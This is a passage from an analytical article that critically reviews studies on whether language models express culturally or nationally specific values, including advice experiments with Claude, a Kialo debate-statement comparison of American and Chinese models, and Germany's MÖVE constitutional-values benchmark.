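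The paper's results suggest that the advice agreed with the survey answers in direction but not in strength. About 30% of the texts clearly recommended one side, and another 61% presented several views but leaned toward one. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of the texts on gender and family but in only 13% of those on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. A survey rating of 10 can therefore correspond to rather cautious advice. The coding model also never scored advice above 9 on a ten-point scale, so some disagreement with the survey answers was unavoidable.

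One clear advantage of the advice version was that Claude answered all 715 requests. It refused 15% of the survey questions, and 44% when they came without instructions. But many of the refusals concerned religion, and advice about a family quarrel over religion is only indirect evidence of how a model would answer a question about God.

Pourdavood also added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" to each request to test whether Claude adapts to the user's country. Across 12 countries, this barely changed the positions implied by the advice. The average effect was about 0.11 standard deviations, and the effect was not statistically significant in any country. The position changed in 138 of the 545 cases with survey data for comparison, and moved toward the country's average in 83 of those 138 (60%). Some of these changes may be noise, because Claude answered each request only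 once, at a high temperature.

Country framing had a much larger effect on GPT-4o's survey answers. But with country framing the model is told to imitate someone, whereas a user who mentions living in Egypt wants help. The two studies also used different models and questions, but how well a model imitates an Egyptian is weak evidence of how it will advise a user in Egypt.

A localized model could differ from a general one by taking local circumstances into account without being told to. Pourdavood tested only Claude and only in English, so the study can't show whether any localized model does this, and not everyone would want one to. The father of a gay son in Egypt might need different practical advice from one in Sweden, but that doesn't mean the model should share the average Egyptian view of homosexuality.

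### Debate statements and real conversations

Kharchenko and colleagues (2025) asked models for advice on dilemmas based on five of Hofstede's dimensions. According to the summary in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026), the models could tell opposing values apart but didn't apply them consistently in their advice, even when the prompt specified a nationality. If so, survey scores from prompts that specify a country probably overstate how well a model would follow the same values when helping someone.

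Negru and colleagues' own study gives more support to the idea that models reflect their country of origin. They collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5) considered arguments on both sides and then agreed or disagreed. The American models generally agreed with banning unpaid internships and the Chinese ones did not, which the researchers interpret as greater Chinese acceptance of hierarchy. The differences between the two groups of models broadly followed those between American and Chinese people on all six of Hofstede's dimensions.

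But this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which greatly exaggerates the differences. Each statement has a score from −2 to +2 on a dimension, and the sign is reversed if a model disagrees with the statement. The average is then converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose 100 statements are each worth +1, and the American models agree with all of them and the Chinese models with 90.

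| Statements included | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Only the 10 on which they disagree | 75 | 25 | 50 |

The direction of the differences is more informative than their size. Six matches out of six would be unlikely by chance if the dimensions were independent, but they overlap because one statement can count toward several. Models from the same four families also assigned the scores, although human checks mostly supported the scores. The study therefore gives some reason to think that Chinese and American models differ on public issues, but it doesn't show that they differ as much as Chinese and American people do.

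Agreeing with a debate statement is still stating an opinion. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) instead examined the values Claude expresses in use, across 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values its own replies expressed, and the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Hindi and Arabic replies showed the most warmth, with more politeness, humour and praise for the user's ideas. English and Russian replies put the most emphasis on rigour, for example by challenging assumptions and asking for evidence.

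These differences could affect users. In Anthropic's example, two people ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. But values such as warmth and brevity concern how a model treats its user, and have little to do with the attitudes to divorce, religion and authority that the WVS measures. The four dimensions on which Anthropic compares the languages account for only 15% of the variation in the expressed values. The study shows that a general model can adopt a different manner in each language, but not that its moral positions come any closer to those of the language's speakers.

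### German constitutional values

The most favourable recent evidence for localization comes from Germany. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark covering 39 language models. Bundesdruckerei, the company that makes Germany's passports, developed it to help public authorities choose models. One part tests whether the models express eight values from the German constitution, including human dignity, freedom, equality and the rule of law.

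The models wrote contributions to an imaginary political talk show. For each value there were five scenarios, such as a critical and a positive one, and each model answered every scenario ten times. This produced 400 texts per model. A classifier labelled each text as for the value (2 points), neutral (1) or against it (0), and the score for a scenario is

S = (sum of the ten labels) / 20

Seven texts in favour, two neutral and one against would give 16/20, or 0.8.

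Dalerci and colleagues did the labelling with two models, a large language model acting as a judge and GottBERT, a smaller German model. They had trained GottBERT on political parties' explanations of their positions in Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that helps voters compare parties. With GottBERT, European models had the highest median score on most of the eight values, followed by American and then Chinese models. Nearly all models scored high when the judge did the labelling, whatever their origin. Only freedom then showed a clear regional difference, with a median of 0.83 for European models and 0.67 for Chinese ones.

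The table shows some of the models for which the paper lists both scores.

| Model | Developer's region | Judge | GottBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Europe | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| SauerkrautLM Mixtral 8x7B | Europe | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B | United States | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | United States | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 30B | China | 0.98 | 0.61 |
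| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0.96 | 0.59 |

The judge rated almost every text favourable, so its scores could show little difference between regions. GottBERT's scores varied more between models, but possibly for reasons unrelated to values. It was trained on parties' justifications of specific policies, which differ from talk-show speeches, and it may have classified discussion of objections as opposition. Small models scored worse than larger ones with the judge but better on most values with GottBERT, which would make sense if larger models wrote more complicated arguments. Dalerci and colleagues don't test this explanation.

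Neither method measures commitment to the constitution directly. According to the paper, the labels approximate how balanced the argument is, so a text that defends freedom but also discusses its legal limits, as a German constitutional lawyer might well do, may score lower than simple praise.

Dalerci and colleagues claim only "preliminary evidence" that a model's origin affects its values, and warn that the regional groups are small and unequal, with 18 American models, 16 European and 5 Chinese. They also leave open whether the high scores reflect real alignment or just a tendency to write positively. They advise testing a model's values before choosing it, instead of relying on where it was made.

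The same benchmark shows that expressing German values and knowing German politics don't go together. When models had to say whether each of 64 parties would agree with Wahl-O-Mat proposals, the Chinese DeepSeek R1 and the American GPT-4o mini tied for first with 67% correct. The best European model, Mistral Small 3.1, scored 64.5%.

The regional labels are also of limited use in explaining the scores. SauerkrautLM Mixtral and Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral are German and American adaptations of the same French model, and their GottBERT scores differ by only 0.005. The judge scores are 0.969 for the German version and 0.964 for the original French model. Neither German nor American fine-tuning seems to have made much difference to this model.
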